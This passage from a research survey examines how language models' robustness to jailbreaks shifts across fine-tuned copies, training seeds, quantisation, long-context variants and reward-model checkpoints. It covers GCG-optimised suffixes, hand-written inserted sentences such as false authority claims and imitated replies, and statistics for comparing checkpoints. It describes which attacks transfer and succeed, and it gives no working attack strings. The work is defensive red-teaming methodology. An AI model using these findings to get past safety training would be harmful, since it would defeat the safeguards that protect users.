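The zeros also depend on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the prompt contains a trap string, even when the model gives a harmful answer, because the developer could trace the attack. New searches with the same attack against the adapted copies produced 91 real jailbreaks, apparently in 300 attempts, and all 91 count as failures. The copies are therefore much less robust to a new search than the reported attack success rates suggest. The rule probably does not explain the zeros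 for reused suffixes, because a suffix found on an original model has no particular reason to contain a trap string.

Khan and Akhil P found far more continuity between the released version of Laya and a copy they fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. They ran the same 45 attacks on both models, and the Spearman correlation between their success rates was 0.95. They conclude that a string that works on the public model will tend to work on a privately fine-tuned copy.

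All 45 attacks were hand-written edits, such as a sentence claiming that a reviewer had confirmed a certain answer. None came from a gradient-guided or learned search, so the correlation may not apply to optimised suffixes. Such a suffix may depend on details of the weights that fine-tuning changes, whereas a hand-written sentence depends on its meaning, which both versions can process.

The rank correlation can also be high when robustness changes a lot. If fine-tuning halved every success rate, the correlation would be exactly 1. Here, the average success rate over five groups of inserted sentences fell from 55.8% to 31.2%. Some attacks lost much more of their effect. For example, a sentence saying that the answer was definitely not a certain option made the released model switch to that option on 32% of texts, but made the fine-tuned copy do so on only 3%.

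The ranking of attacks may change with other kinds of fine-tuning. On Khan and Akhil P's main copy, false claims of authority and text that imitated a model's reply both succeeded about 37% of the time. On another copy, trained on extra examples in other languages, the imitation still succeeded 36% of the time, but the claims of authority succeeded only 15% of the time.

Du and colleagues tested optimised suffixes on copies trained as a defence, and Khan and Akhil P tested hand-written attacks on ordinary copies. Neither study tested optimised suffixes on ordinary copies, which is the case that matters most for suffixes. A team could fill this gap by fine-tuning one chat model on several harmless tasks, saving checkpoints along the way, and testing suffixes optimised against the original model on each checkpoint. That would show how much fine-tuning it takes before the suffixes stop working.

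Technical changes made for reasons other than safety can also affect robustness. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Wang and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5 models slightly more robust, especially to gradient-based attacks. They suggest that it filters out noisy features that attacks exploit, but rounding the weights may also make the gradients a worse guide for the search. The version of Phi-3 Mini that accepts 128,000 tokens was 11 to 16 points more vulnerable than the 4,000-token version to three attacks that use long prompts or conversations, but GCG's success rate was slightly lower, at 44% compared with 47%.

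### Two runs that differ only in the seed

A difference between two checkpoints may be an accident of training. Khan and Akhil P trained their main copy of Laya a second time with a different seed. Both copies classified 87.1% of the unattacked texts correctly. Across 13 groups of attacks, their success rates differed by 1.1 points on average. (The abstract lists a second seed among the runs that did not take place, but the paper gives results for one.)

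Khan and Akhil P treat differences smaller than 1.1 points as noise, but an average difference is too low a threshold. Suppose that changing the seed moves each success rate by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. The average gap between two runs is then:

2s / √π ≈ 1.13s

A gap of 1.1 points gives a standard deviation, s, of about 1 point, so gaps between two runs would exceed 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.7 points, only 5% of the time. A difference between two fine-tuned versions, each trained once, should be at least that large before anyone attributes it to the training recipe. On one set of three attack groups, two seeds with the same recipe differed by 2.3 points on average.

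The 2.7-point figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from a single pair of runs on one small decision model with fixed attacks. An optimised attack adds its own randomness because each search can end on a different suffix. Seed noise in the robustness of chat models could be much larger. DPO's effect on Tulu3, between 17 and 33 points, is probably too large for such noise to explain, but noise might account for the 2-point change under GCG after RLVR.

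### Checkpoints of reward models

Ehghaghi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Du and colleagues attacked generators, while Khan and Akhil P attacked decision models. None of the four studies follows a reward model from one checkpoint to the next.

Two earlier results suggest that a reward model's robustness could change considerably from one checkpoint to the next. Extra training made some of Tamber and colleagues' reward models much harder to attack than others of similar accuracy, and Bukharin and colleagues found errors specific to a single training run. If a suffix fails on a new checkpoint, it may therefore have stopped working by chance, and other suffixes may have started to work.

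Comparisons of reward-model checkpoints also have to allow for changes in the scale of the scores. In the example below, the suffix raises the rejected response's score less on the new checkpoint, but only the new checkpoint fails.

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score of the rejected response | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Increase from the suffix | 2.5 | 2.0 |
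| Rejected response with the suffix | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does it outscore the chosen response? | No | Yes |

The gap between the two responses' scores shrank from 3 points to 1.5, so the suffix could reverse the preference with a smaller change in score. A developer who compared only the size of that change would wrongly conclude that the update had made the reward model more robust. Counting preference flips on the same pairs of responses avoids this error, and reporting the typical gap between responses for each checkpoint shows whether a change came from the suffix's effect or from the scale of the scores.

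### What to test again after an update

Robustness does not necessarily improve from one release to the next. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes seven releases of TinyLlama's chat model, from version 0.1 to version 1.0. The average attack success rates against them were, in order, 50%, 26%, 46%, 46%, 45%, 58% and 59%. A team that tested only version 0.2 and assumed later releases were equally robust would have underestimated their attack success rates by at least 19 percentage points.

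The quickest check is to run the old suffixes on the new version. If they still work, the weakness remains. If they fail, that is only weak evidence of robustness, as Kim and colleagues showed with their "purple" defences, so the team also needs to search for new suffixes against the updated model. It should repeat the search on the old version with the same settings and judge, because a change in the software or the chat template could otherwise look like a change in robustness. For a generator, the team should also test both versions on the same requests without suffixes. Otherwise a general drop in refusals, like MiniCPM's after DPO, could be mistaken for a new weakness to suffixes.

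Testing with one kind of attack is not enough, because SafeRL showed an improvement under PAIR but a decline under GCG. An overall result can also hide changes for particular kinds of request. The template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against SafeRL on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests, and it was more efficient on cybercrime requests than it had been before the safety training. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that an audit that uses saved checkpoints can expose weaknesses that a test of the finished model misses.

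Testing both versions on the same requests makes smaller changes detectable. Suppose a team attacks both with 200 requests and gets these results:

| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resisted | 115 | 25 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 50 |

The old version failed on 60 requests and the new one on 75, so the success rate rose from 30% to 37.5%. Let b be the 25 requests that became vulnerable, c the 10 that became safe, and n the total. The change and its standard error are:

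change = (b − c) / n = 7.5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% interval for the change runs from about 2 to 13 points, so the new version is probably easier to attack. If the team had treated the two rates as separate samples rather than paired ones, the interval would have run from about −2 to 17 points, and the result would have looked inconclusive. The team should also repeat the searches with different seeds, since the interval does not cover variation between seeds.

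Even a clear result applies only to the two checkpoints the team tested. That is enough to decide whether to release the update. The team would need more evidence to attribute a change in robustness to a particular training stage. They would have to train the model more than once both with and without that stage, and check that the difference exceeds the variation between seeds.

The tests should use the exact version that people will run, including its quantisation, chat template and any safety filter. If the developer changes one of these, the old result no longer applies, even if the weights are the same.
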